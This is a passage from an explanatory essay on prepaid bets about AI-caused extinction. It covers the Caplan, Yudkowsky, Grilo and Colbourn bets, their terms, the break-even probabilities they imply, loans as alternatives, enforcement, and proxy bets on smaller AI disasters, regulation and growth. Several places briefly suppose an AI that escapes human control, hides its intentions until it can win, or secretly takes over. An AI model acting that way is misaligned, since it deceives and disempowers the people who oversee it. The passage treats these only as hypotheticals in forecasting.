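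The prepayment helps the pessimist only if they use the money before extinction. A pessimist who leaves the $100 in a bank gets nothing from having been right. This makes it hard to protect the optimist against non-payment, because a pessimist who had to place $200 with a lawyer as security would have less money to use than before the bet.

Greg Colbourn ran into this problem when he looked for people to bet with. Someone told him a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would require him to lock up far more than he owed, in case the currency's price fell. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he says he would rather rely on his public reputation, which he values more than the sums involved. He accepts, though, that he can't expect strangers to take his word for it.

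### The three public bets

The best-known prepaid bet is the one Bryan Caplan made with Yudkowsky in January 2017. As Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human interests has ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT.

Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. In a comment on Caplan's original post, he explained that in 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky decided to use Caplan's luck and his own lack of it to save the world. The terms of the bet required Caplan's announcement to mention this plan and Yudkowsky's strong preference that the world survive. Yudkowsky warned that the bet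 didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so it is weak evidence that he seriously expected the world to end before 2030. He did add that survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

Vasco Grilo's bet with Colbourn, announced in June 2024, involved far more money. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Colbourn supports PauseAI and agreed to count the gift as the advance payment due to him. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo said he preferred The Humane League, an animal charity. If he dies or can't decide, the money goes to the last organisation he named.

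The inflation adjustment uses American consumer prices from April 2024 to December 2027, even though the debt is in euros. If those prices rise by 12%, Colbourn will owe €22,400.

Colbourn had been offering a similar bet on X for about a year. He would have preferred a deadline five years away but accepted 2027 to get the first bet agreed. He had also hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI development to speed up, but Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety.

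Caplan (2026) announced a third bet on his blog, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. He had paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had accepted the same terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says he got a much better deal this time, because he will double his money in under four years instead of about twelve. He adds that AI's rapid progress since 2017 should make people who expect doom think this deal is worse for him.

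| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed after survival, before inflation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | start of 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, June 2024 | €10,000, to PauseAI | €20,000 | end of 2027 |
| Caplan and Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | start of 2030 |

In each bet, the repayment is twice the advance payment, although the 2017 bet lasts more than three times as long as either of the others. Both of Caplan's bets end at the start of 2030, while the 2030 forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard cover one more year.

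A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 to make a bet. Yudkowsky will owe the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. The bet has no deadline, so it concerns how dangerous superintelligence would be, while Caplan's bets also depend on when it arrives.

### How the 2017 terms define the end of the world

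Yudkowsky wrote the detailed resolution criteria. Caplan wins if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" at the deadline, and this rule overrides everything else in the agreement.

Yudkowsky wins only if no such humans remain and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment is all the matter and energy our descendants could one day reach and use. Yudkowsky says he is really trying to prevent its loss.

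The second condition keeps him from winning in some happy futures. Suppose everyone chose to copy their mind into a computer and give up their body, helped by an AI that served them well. No biological humans would remain, but the AI wouldn't be wasting the endowment, so the world wouldn't count as having ended. In that future, the Manifold question on extinction from any cause would resolve to Yes, and jack notes that traders who bet on Yes could collect their winnings.

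If it is unclear whether the world has ended, a third party acceptable to both sides decides, giving most weight to what has happened to the endowment. It is hard to think of a case in which anyone could use this rule, because the judge would have to be alive in some form, and Caplan has already won if any living, non-uploaded humans remain on the Earth's surface. The rule could apply only if everyone left is an upload or lives underground or in space.

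The rules on human control depend on what the person responsible intended. Caplan wins if someone who wanted to end the world in a specific way controls an AGI and uses it to do so, but not if someone builds an AGI because it seems like a great idea and then releases it. An intermediate case would be a terrorist who orders an AGI to kill one country's population and then watches it kill everyone. Yudkowsky would have the better claim there, because the terrorist neither wanted that result nor controlled the AGI at the end.

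The bet is settled by appearances, so a hidden takeover doesn't count. Caplan wins if people still seem to be living on the Earth and nobody definitely knows that anything involving AGI has happened. Without this rule, Yudkowsky could refuse to pay by claiming that an AI had already taken over and was deceiving everyone, or that the real world had ended and we were living in a simulation of it, and no evidence could prove him wrong.

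The remaining terms cover ordinary problems that could arise during a long bet. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, if that heir inherits more than $200 in value from him. If the American consumer price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two sides will choose another measure or ask a third party, so that Caplan still gets back twice what he paid. One reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

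### Three difficult cases

The bets and the Manifold question give different answers in some cases:

| Case | Caplan's two bets | Grilo and Colbourn | Manifold question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all but 3,000 people, who live on the Earth's surface | Caplan wins | Colbourn's side owes only if he or an heir survives | No |
| AI takes control but leaves people alive | Caplan wins | Colbourn's side owes | No |
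| A pandemic unrelated to AI kills everyone | Caplan wins but can't collect | nobody owes anything | Yes, but nobody can collect |

If AI left 3,000 survivors, Yudkowsky would lose the bet despite being right about nearly everything. The same event would count as extinction under the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's definition. Caplan would win, but if the survivors were a random sample of eight billion people, his chance of being among them would be about 1 in 2.7 million. If the survivors were all in a deep bunker, a strict reader could say that Yudkowsky had won because nobody was left on the surface. Their location wouldn't matter on Manifold, where the question counts humans anywhere.

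If AI took permanent control but kept people alive, Yudkowsky would lose under the rule about living humans, even if the AI were wasting the whole cosmic endowment. He accepted this when he wrote the terms, and said he thought Caplan was predicting survival. But the bet leaves out the loss of human control that Nikola Jurkovic and Paul Christiano also fear, so both could be right even if Caplan wins. Caplan might then have trouble collecting if the AI had abolished money or taken over the banks.

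Grilo's bet is the simplest to settle because it depends only on whether Colbourn or an heir is alive, not on AI or the rest of humanity. If a local disaster killed Colbourn and all his heirs while eight billion other people survived, nobody would owe Grilo anything. In that very unlikely case, Grilo would lose despite being right about extinction.

If humanity died out for a reason unrelated to AI, Caplan would win the bet, but nobody would be left to pay him. He pointed this out in 2017 and said he would have happily offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. Restricting the bet to AI can change who wins, but it makes almost no difference to who gets the money. A lender deciding whether to accept such a bet therefore has to consider every way humanity could die out. A lender who agreed with the tournament's superforecasters about the risks before 2030 would think nuclear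 war more likely than AI to leave nobody alive to repay the money.

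## What probability does a prepaid bet reveal, and should a pessimist accept one?

In all three public bets, the pessimist owes two inflation-adjusted dollars for every dollar received. If a dollar at the deadline were worth as much to the pessimist as a dollar today, they would break even at a 50% chance of extinction, because they would repay $2 half the time and nothing the other half. But people pay interest to have money sooner, so a pessimist can gain from these terms at a lower probability.

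### The pessimist's break-even probability

Call the repayment multiple *k* and the length of the bet in years *T*. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, above inflation, at which the pessimist could borrow or invest. A dollar invested at that rate grows to (1 + *r*)ᵀ dollars by the deadline, so a debt of *k* dollars due then costs *k* / (1 + *r*)ᵀ in today's money. The pessimist pays it only if humanity survives. If *p* is the probability of extinction, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *k* / (1 + *r*)ᵀ, and the bet breaks even when this equals the dollar received at the start:

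break-even probability = 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ / *k*

In Bryan Caplan's 2026 bet, Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 about 3.7 years later if humanity survives. At 5% annual interest, $417 invested at the start would grow to $500 by then. A 40% chance of extinction would reduce his expected repayment from $417 to $250 in present value, so he gains on average only if the probability is higher than that.

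| Real interest rate | 2017 bet (13 years) | Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan (about 3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |
| 10% | below zero | 29% |
| 15% | below zero | 16% |

Where the figure is below zero, the pessimist should accept even if extinction is impossible.

Caplan called his 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have turned $100 into $200 over the 13 years by investing it instead. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

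We can't treat 35% as Yudkowsky's own probability either, because he proposed the bet partly as a joke. One of Caplan's readers complained that the bet had too many variables for anyone to infer much about beliefs, and asked him to say what it was worth to him in today's money.

Colbourn's terms are much harsher, because doubling in 3.7 years is a real interest rate of about 21% a year. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes another deal in which he accepted a similar rate. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, as long as more than a billion people were alive on each date.

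The total is only one and a half times the gift, but part of it is due after 16 months, so the return is again about 21% a year. Assuming 5% interest and a constant annual risk, Colbourn would break even on any of these three deals if that risk were about 13%. For the deal with bruce, that means roughly a one-in-three chance that a disaster leaves a billion people or fewer alive by January 2028.

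### The optimist's condition

The optimist risks both extinction and non-payment. If *q* is the chance that the pessimist fails to pay given that humanity survives, the optimist gets back an average of (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *k* for each dollar. For the bet to be worthwhile, this has to be more than (1 + *r*)ᵀ, which is what the dollar would have grown to elsewhere.

Vasco Grilo keeps his investments in a fund of global shares, and when he assessed his own bet he assumed the fund would keep returning 5% a year after inflation. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, €1 in the fund would grow to €1.20. He was due to receive €2 for each €1 he paid, so to match the fund he needed to expect at least 60% of the payment to arrive. He expected 90%.

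Nearly all of the missing 10% must be Grilo's allowance for Colbourn not paying in full, because his estimate of extinction risk, one in ten million a year, gives only about 1 in 2.7 million for the whole bet. From Grilo's acceptance alone, we could conclude only that he put the chance of either extinction or non-payment below 40%.

Even that may be too much, because Grilo might otherwise have left the €10,000 in the fund until 2028, and extinction would have made the fund worthless too. In that case, the chance of extinction cancels out, as it does for someone deciding whether to buy a No share on a prediction market, and he would have needed only a 60% chance that Colbourn would pay if humanity survived. Someone who shared Colbourn's fears but had no better use for the money before 2028 could have taken Grilo's side.

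### Small probabilities disappear

Accepting or refusing a prepaid bet shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. For Colbourn's terms, that threshold is 40% when interest is 5%, so people at 45% and 95% should both accept, and people at 35% and one in a billion should both refuse.

Two people could get closer to the true figure by haggling over the multiple. The table shows the fair repayment for a 3.6-year bet at 5%, if nobody worried about non-payment.

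| Chance of extinction before the deadline | Fair repayment for each dollar |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.192 |
| 0.47% | $1.198 |
| 1% | $1.204 |
| 10% | $1.324 |
| 30% | $1.703 |
| 50% | $2.384 |

The first row is an ordinary loan. The second uses the 0.47% chance of a global catastrophe by the end of 2030 that the Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models gave, which adds less than a cent per dollar. On a $10,000 bet that is about $56, less than a lawyer would charge to write the contract. Disagreeing over whether the interest rate should be 5% or 6% changes the fair repayment by about four cents, as much as a 3.4% chance of extinction would. An optimist would ask for the same extra six cents whether they feared a 5% chance of extinction or a 5% chance of non-payment.

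Prepaid bets could therefore distinguish Colbourn from Grilo, but never Grilo from the superforecasters or the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They also work poorly for estimates near 10%. A pessimist who gives extinction a 10% chance before the deadline would promise at most $1.32. An optimist who thinks extinction impossible but sees a 10% chance of non-payment would want at least $1.32. Neither can expect to gain from the bet, even though the pessimist sees a serious chance of extinction within four years. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a whole decade, so he would have even less room for a deal unless he puts most of that probability before 2031.

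### Money set aside for repayment

The formula assumes that the pessimist can spend the advance payment before extinction. A pessimist who receives $100 but locks up the $200 they owe has $100 less to spend than before the bet. If everyone dies, the $200 is useless, and if humanity survives, it goes to the optimist. The pessimist is $100 worse off in both cases, so even someone certain of extinction should refuse. If the locked money earns 5% a year, $167 is enough to cover a bet like Colbourn's, still more than the $100 received.

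Yudkowsky put this objection to Colbourn online. A commenter under Grilo's announcement of the bet agreed that a pessimist who locks up the repayment has no obvious financial gain. Another was surprised that Colbourn didn't see the point, arguing that if he wanted PauseAI to have money, donating it himself would be better than locking up at least twice as much to get somebody else to donate it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI safety, wrote in the same discussion that betting on doom "can't possibly be good for you", with two exceptions. One is a pessimist who plans to spend all their money before the debt falls due. The other is someone who expects very high investment returns, and is therefore "not really" betting on doom. He thinks people mistakenly count how much money they hold over time instead of how much they consume.

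Colbourn replied that he intended to keep about half his money for more than five years anyway, because he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of lasting that long. He could repay Grilo from those savings without giving up anything he had planned to spend, and to that extent his reply answers the objection.

But at a 5% annual return, the savings were also a cheaper source of cash. If Colbourn had sold €10,000 of investments and donated the proceeds, he would have been about €12,000 poorer in January 2028. Under the bet he will be €20,000 poorer, before inflation. The bet is cheaper only if the investments would have more than doubled, which Colbourn expected on average. He said this was part of his reason for betting, though not the main one. At returns above 21% a year his break-even probability is zero, so by his own forecast the terms were attractive even if AI was harmless. That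 fits Stein-Perlman's second exception rather well and makes the bet poor evidence of what Colbourn thinks about extinction.

### A loan instead of a bet

The economist Scott Sumner had a similar complaint about the 2017 bet. He asked Caplan, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" No one repays a debt if both lender and borrower are dead, so every loan is already a prepaid bet on survival. Sumner added that the bet was fine if it was meant to get two prominent people on record.

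A pessimist should then simply take the cheapest loan. Stein-Perlman thought Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 after four years:

| | At the start | If everyone dies | If humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo's bet | €10,000 for PauseAI | Colbourn repays nothing | Colbourn's side owes €20,000 plus inflation |
| Stein-Perlman's loan | €10,000 for PauseAI | Colbourn repays nothing | Colbourn owes about €15,000 |

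The loan is at least as good in every column, whatever the probability of extinction. Many personal loans require monthly payments, which would reduce the advantage because the borrower would repay some of the money before extinction. The break-even formula compares the bet with doing nothing, so it is the wrong test for a pessimist who can borrow the same sum more cheaply.

*How can I bet on short timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument from the pessimist's side. The writer gives a 50% chance that the world passes a "point of no return" by 2030, after which money will be useless to them. A reader suggested that the writer take $100 now and return $1,000 in 2035. The writer called this "strictly inferior" to a low-interest loan, which would cost perhaps $130. They also had enough money for their research but were short of knowledge and help. They wondered about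 a bet in labour, in which a colleague who expected slower progress would work for five years as if the writer's timeline were right, and the writer would then work as if the colleague's were. The pessimist would still benefit first, but a bank loan could not replace the colleague's help.

A LessWrong user compared Yudkowsky's $200 repayment with a bank loan at 6%, which would have grown from $100 to $213 in 13 years, and concluded that Yudkowsky had got a slightly better deal than the bank's. The user overlooked the inflation adjustment, which will raise the repayment to about $259 if prices rise by 2% a year. The same user first thought that a higher repayment would turn the loan into a proper bet, then realised that Yudkowsky would respond to worse terms by borrowing from a bank instead. When the user emailed Caplan about the problem, Caplan said that he knew all this and had taken the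 best odds he could get.

If pessimists could borrow as much as they liked, no optimist could get more than the bank's rate out of them, and we could learn nothing about extinction from the terms. Grilo replies that cheap loans run out, and that a pessimist should borrow from banks until the next loan would be as expensive as the available bets, then use both. On this view, someone who turns down a worthwhile bet because loans are cheaper should be taking out more loans. Grilo is right that the cheaper loans should come first. The break-even formula works for a pessimist who has used up the cheaper credit, so we would need to know what other loans a person could have had before inferring a probability from their bet.

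### Colbourn's reasons for accepting

Colbourn said he couldn't get a bank loan. His only income, from letting a property, was small and irregular, and a lender had already refused him a mortgage on that property. In his experience, lenders look at income and don't care if an applicant has millions in assets.

He already had a loan against his cryptocurrency and could borrow more that way. The rate was around 10% when he wrote, but he worried that it might rise above 15% and that he might lose his collateral if the lending service failed. Over the length of Grilo's bet, €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%. Both are well below €20,000 plus inflation, so on price alone he should have extended that loan before taking the bet.

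Stein-Perlman suggested another way to borrow. An investor with $20,000 in shares can sell them, spend $10,000, and put the other $10,000 into an investment that uses borrowed money to double its exposure. They still gain and lose as if they owned $20,000 of shares. Colbourn objected that the borrowing fees could be high and that a 50% fall would wipe out the investment. A prepaid bet avoids that second risk because the optimist can't demand the money early if the pessimist's investments do badly. This protection is worth paying something for, though perhaps not 21% a year.

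He also argued that $10,000 for PauseAI's advocacy in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If he was right, he had a strong reason to get cash to PauseAI quickly, but he could also have done that with a loan.

Colbourn bet mainly for publicity, to show how serious he was and to challenge people who were sure that AI posed no near-term danger. He said it would be a win if the attention led even one more person to take the risk as seriously as he did. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, but before Grilo, his offer on X had found only one taker, for about $30.

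A loan can't provide this kind of publicity, so Colbourn has a good reply to Stein-Perlman. But the publicity makes Colbourn's probability harder to infer. If he valued the attention from Grilo's bet at €3,000, he would get €13,000 of benefit at the start, and with interest at 5% his break-even probability would fall from 40% to 22%. At €5,000, it would fall to 10%, and above about €6,700 the bet would be worth making even if extinction were impossible.

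Some commenters disliked this. One thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgement about the facts if the bettor expects to lose money on it and make up the loss in publicity, but credited Colbourn with being unusually open about his motives. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, since he put the chance of never having to repay at 50%. With interest at 5%, that probability gives him an average gain of about €1,600 on the €10,000. Even if he was sincere, the bet may have been an expensive way to borrow.

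### Will the pessimist pay?

The optimist wants the pessimist to keep enough money to repay the debt, but the pessimist benefits most by spending everything. One commenter on Grilo's bet concluded that a pessimist who is nearly certain of doom, and who thinks the money could help prevent it, should spend all the money and worry about their reputation only if they survive. The commenter thought nobody could rationally accept such a bet in good faith, and was wary of offering one.

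One of Caplan's readers had raised a related problem in 2017. Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was tied to his belief in the danger, and the reader expected Caplan to reassess that reliability as AI developed. Besides judging whether the borrower will have a job, as any lender would, the lender in this bet has to judge whether a new AI model might frighten the borrower into spending all their money before 2030.

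Colbourn denied that he would do this. He said that only "an immoral sociopath" would plan to spend the money and ignore the shame of not paying. He added that he wouldn't do it even if he thought the world was 90% doomed, because people sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had created the danger.

Grilo believed him, partly because Grilo, unlike Colbourn, expected the world at the end of 2027 to look about as dangerous as it did in 2024, and so saw no reason for Colbourn to become more desperate in the meantime. He had also asked about Colbourn's finances. Colbourn rarely held much cash but expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027, assuming no upheaval from AI. Even at the bottom of that range, the debt would be around 4% of his wealth. That makes payment likely, but it also makes the bet a smaller sacrifice than €20,000 might suggest. A reader of the 2017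 post made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's $200, joking that people were using trivial sums to prove they were sincere about the most important issues of the day.

Other people who wanted to bet against Colbourn asked for security. One would have staked up to $10,000 if an asset such as a building backed the debt. Another commenter, Jason, warned Grilo that a bet secured on a house might legally count as a mortgage. It would then have to follow all the rules for mortgage lending, and a court might find the interest rate illegally high. Even with a valid claim on the house, Grilo might have had to wait for Colbourn to sell it and for other lenders to take their share.

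Unlike with money in a locked account, the pessimist can keep using a house until the deadline, either by living in it or by renting it out, though they can't sell it or borrow against it as freely. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the result is known. This protects the optimist completely, but the pessimist again can't use the money in the meantime.

The arrangement with bruce is meant to make the promise enforceable without locking up any assets. Both sides treat the payments as gifts, with Colbourn's depending on how many people are alive, and others can use the deed as a template. The deed was only the easiest option bruce could find, and a court might not enforce it. Splitting Colbourn's payment into two instalments also helps. If Colbourn had missed the one due in July 2026, bruce would have known 18 months before the larger one was due and could have warned other people.

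People with reputations to protect can make large bets without security. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on the American economy in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stand to lose $60,000 and their opponents, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, $240,000. The contract rules out escrow and calls the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". But nobody pays until the result is known, so a dishonest loser can only withhold their own money, whereas a dishonest pessimist in a prepaid bet can keep money the other side has already paid.

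A LessWrong commenter proposed giving the pessimist a year after the deadline to pay. The pessimist could then spend everything beforehand and, if humanity survived, earn the money to repay the optimist. This removes the need to set money aside, provided the pessimist has a good income and the optimist trusts them to use it for the debt. The arrangement would suit a well-paid engineer better than Colbourn, but even the engineer might be unable to pay if AI has taken their job.

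### Are pessimists who don't borrow insincere?

Caplan ends *Another End-of-the-World Bet* by saying he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

How much they should borrow depends on the probability and the date. Someone who puts a 10% chance on extinction within four years is assuming a hazard rate of about 2.6% a year. To them, a loan at 8% costs about as much as a loan at 5% would cost someone who saw no danger. That might justify repaying a mortgage more slowly or taking a better holiday, but hardly massive borrowing, because they still expect a 90% chance of being alive and having to repay. If they put the chance at 50% instead, the hazard rate is about 16% a year. They can then expect to repay less than they borrowed, so Caplan's question is fair.

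Asking a pessimist to accept a prepaid bet is also fair only if the disaster would cancel the debt. Nikola Jurkovic's estimate of about 50% for 2030 includes futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge, and he might still have to repay the money in those futures.

Andy Jones, replying to *How can I bet on short timelines*, points out that most lenders will offer at best slightly more than the value of a borrower's collateral, because the borrower might not repay. A pessimist therefore needs substantial assets to borrow a large sum, and someone who has them can often spend them instead. Jones suggests asking charitable funders for a grant, which doesn't have to be repaid but does require a convincing plan for reducing the danger.

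Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he knew of no loan that would let someone benefit substantially from predicting doom. Once you spend the money, you can't use it to repay the loan, and you can borrow only a little against future earnings before you are relying on bankruptcy. When Grilo had earlier encouraged people to ask pessimists about loans, another member replied that "fraud is bad". Jason argued that such a loan would not be fraud if the borrower intended to repay it, and would be able to, if the world survived. That condition permits some borrowing, but it rules out the spending spree that Caplan seems to have in mind.

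Some pessimists have borrowed modestly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that his family had put off repaying student loans because of his views, and that he had bought a car on credit over the longest period available instead of paying cash. He hadn't looked for larger loans because he found the research unpleasant, though he would have accepted a cheap $10,000 loan if somebody had offered it "on a silver platter". That doesn't show that he doubted his views, since people who expect to grow old also put off pension paperwork because it is unpleasant.

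Caplan also assumes that pessimists want to enjoy their last years, but many of them want to prevent the disaster. In answer to a question about loans, one forum member said they had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on the risk and had also increased their spending. A pay cut is expensive whether or not the world ends, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a loan the borrower expects never to repay. A LessWrong user found another reply on X, whose writer asked whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites if they didn't reorganise their finances around it.

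Another economist, Tyler Cowen, makes a similar accusation about the stock market in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He wants worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall below a set level. Cowen thinks few of them do, perhaps because they don't really expect things to be so bad. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously. Chivers thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea if that happens and pointless in the less likely case that everyone dies.

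Cowen replies that most of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay out before anyone died. That is a reasonable argument for someone who expects visible disasters first. But someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that AI would hide its intentions until it could win has no reason to expect a crash in time to spend the money, and can consistently refuse to buy the options. Refusing is harder to excuse in someone who tells governments to expect a series of worsening accidents.

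## What could people bet on instead of extinction?

People could bet on many proxy questions, which they can settle while they are alive and whose answers bear on the risk of extinction. One example is whether an AI system will kill at least 10,000 people before 2030. A pessimist who won such a bet could collect the money and spend it, as the owner of a put option can after a market crash.

A substitute for a bet on extinction by 2030 has to be settled early enough for the winner to use the money. That means well before the end of 2030, when the original question will be answered. The two sides also have to expect different results, or neither will offer odds that the other wants. And the result has to change their views about extinction. Two people could disagree about next year's chip sales, and bet on them, without learning anything about whether AI will kill everyone.

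### When an answer should change someone's mind

A Yes is evidence of a coming catastrophe if it is likelier in a world heading for one than in a world that isn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after a Yes = odds before × (chance of Yes if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of Yes if not)

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her forecasts imply that the chance of such a demonstration is 49% if a catastrophe is coming and 31.5% if not. The first figure is about 1.56 times the second, so seeing the demonstration would raise her odds of catastrophe from 1:4 to about 1.56:4, or from 20% to 28%.

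Suppose that Bob, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.1% but agrees with Alice about the 49% and the 31.5%.

| | Before | After a Yes | After a No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 28% | 15.7% |
| Bob | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.07% |

After a Yes, their forecasts are further apart than before, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way. To bring Bob up to 20%, an event would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bob can give at most a 0.5% chance to any such event, because his forecast today has to equal the average of his forecasts after each possible answer, weighted by how likely he thinks each answer is.

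This makes a bet attractive to a pessimist who thinks the event has a 10% chance, because they can get long odds from Bob. But the bet probably won't settle the argument, since the most likely answer is a No, which would barely change Bob's view.

### Smaller AI disasters

The obvious substitute is a bet on an AI disaster that kills fewer people. In the survey that produced the catastrophe figures for 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 16% chance by 2031, so fair odds would be roughly 5 to 1 against.

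People could settle such a bet easily enough, but the side they took wouldn't reliably reflect how likely they think extinction is. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI far less likely than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, yet they give this event a higher probability than the experts do. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A faulty update that shuts down a hospital's equipment could kill 50 people, and we would learn very little from it about what a superintelligence would do.

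One LessWrong user offered to bet that by 2050 AI will cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people. If that is a yearly rate, it comes to about 80 deaths a year worldwide. Someone could expect that many deaths from AI and still think human extinction absurd.

A higher threshold works better. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an AI system that causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion in damage, within three days. The median participant who was worried about AI gave this a 17% chance by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 3%. If the sceptic sold the worried participant a 10-cent ticket that paid $1 after such a disaster, each would expect to gain 7 cents. The disaster would also raise both sides' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, from about 22% to 32% for the worried participants and from 0.1% to 0.25% for the sceptics.

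### Government action

The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals. This didn't count for the survey question, which was about restricting a release, because the models were already out. The order would have triggered a payout on a contract worded "restricts access" but not on one worded "restricts the initial public release". Anthropic had also voluntarily held back an earlier Mythos model, which some forecasters took as a sign that governments would soon act. That didn't count either,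 because no government had ordered it.

A Yes would also be hard to interpret. A government might restrict a model because it is frighteningly capable, which is bad news, or because officials have become more careful, which is good news.

In the 2023 study, the worried participants gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the United States would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them, and the sceptics gave 10%. That disagreement is wide enough to bet on, but the median person on each side said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the danger at all.

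### Economic change

Bryan Caplan has a bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but hasn't decided whether the result will be wonderful or terrible. Caplan thinks that AI, like electricity, will take decades to have its full effect. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

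Karnofsky breaks even if the probability of output quadrupling in 20 years is one in six. Quadrupling would require growth of about 7.2% a year, and at 3% a year output would not double. He believes his side of the bet would have lost over every previous 20-year period.

Caplan is the judge, and he has to count production that official statistics miss. The terms give the example of AI systems outside human control that build huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes without attacking anybody. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is clear, nobody pays, but a backup judge still names a winner. Karnofsky wins as soon as one year qualifies, so he could collect before 2030.

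The bet is a flawed proxy for extinction because Karnofsky wins if world output booms or collapses, whether or not AI caused it. He would win, for example, if a nuclear war halved world output.

Even a boom that AI clearly caused would be hard to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Of the 22 participants, 10 said such growth would raise their estimate of the danger, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Both the worried group and the sceptics were split. One worried participant, under the alias Vincent, would put the danger at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because economically useful AI and deadly AI probably have a lot in common. Another, Stella, would put it at 1% if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't.

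Stella's reason was that the study's terms excluded production by AI that humans don't control, so growth of 15% would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Caplan's bet counts that production, so 15% growth under its terms would be much less reassuring.

A slump in AI might be a clearer signal. Remmelt, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus, another user, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if two of three things happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Marcus put it at 4%.

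But Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment and leave subscription revenue largely intact, in which case he would be right about the crash and still lose the bet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are now far above those levels, so he has almost certainly lost, whatever happens to investment.

### What would change each side's mind

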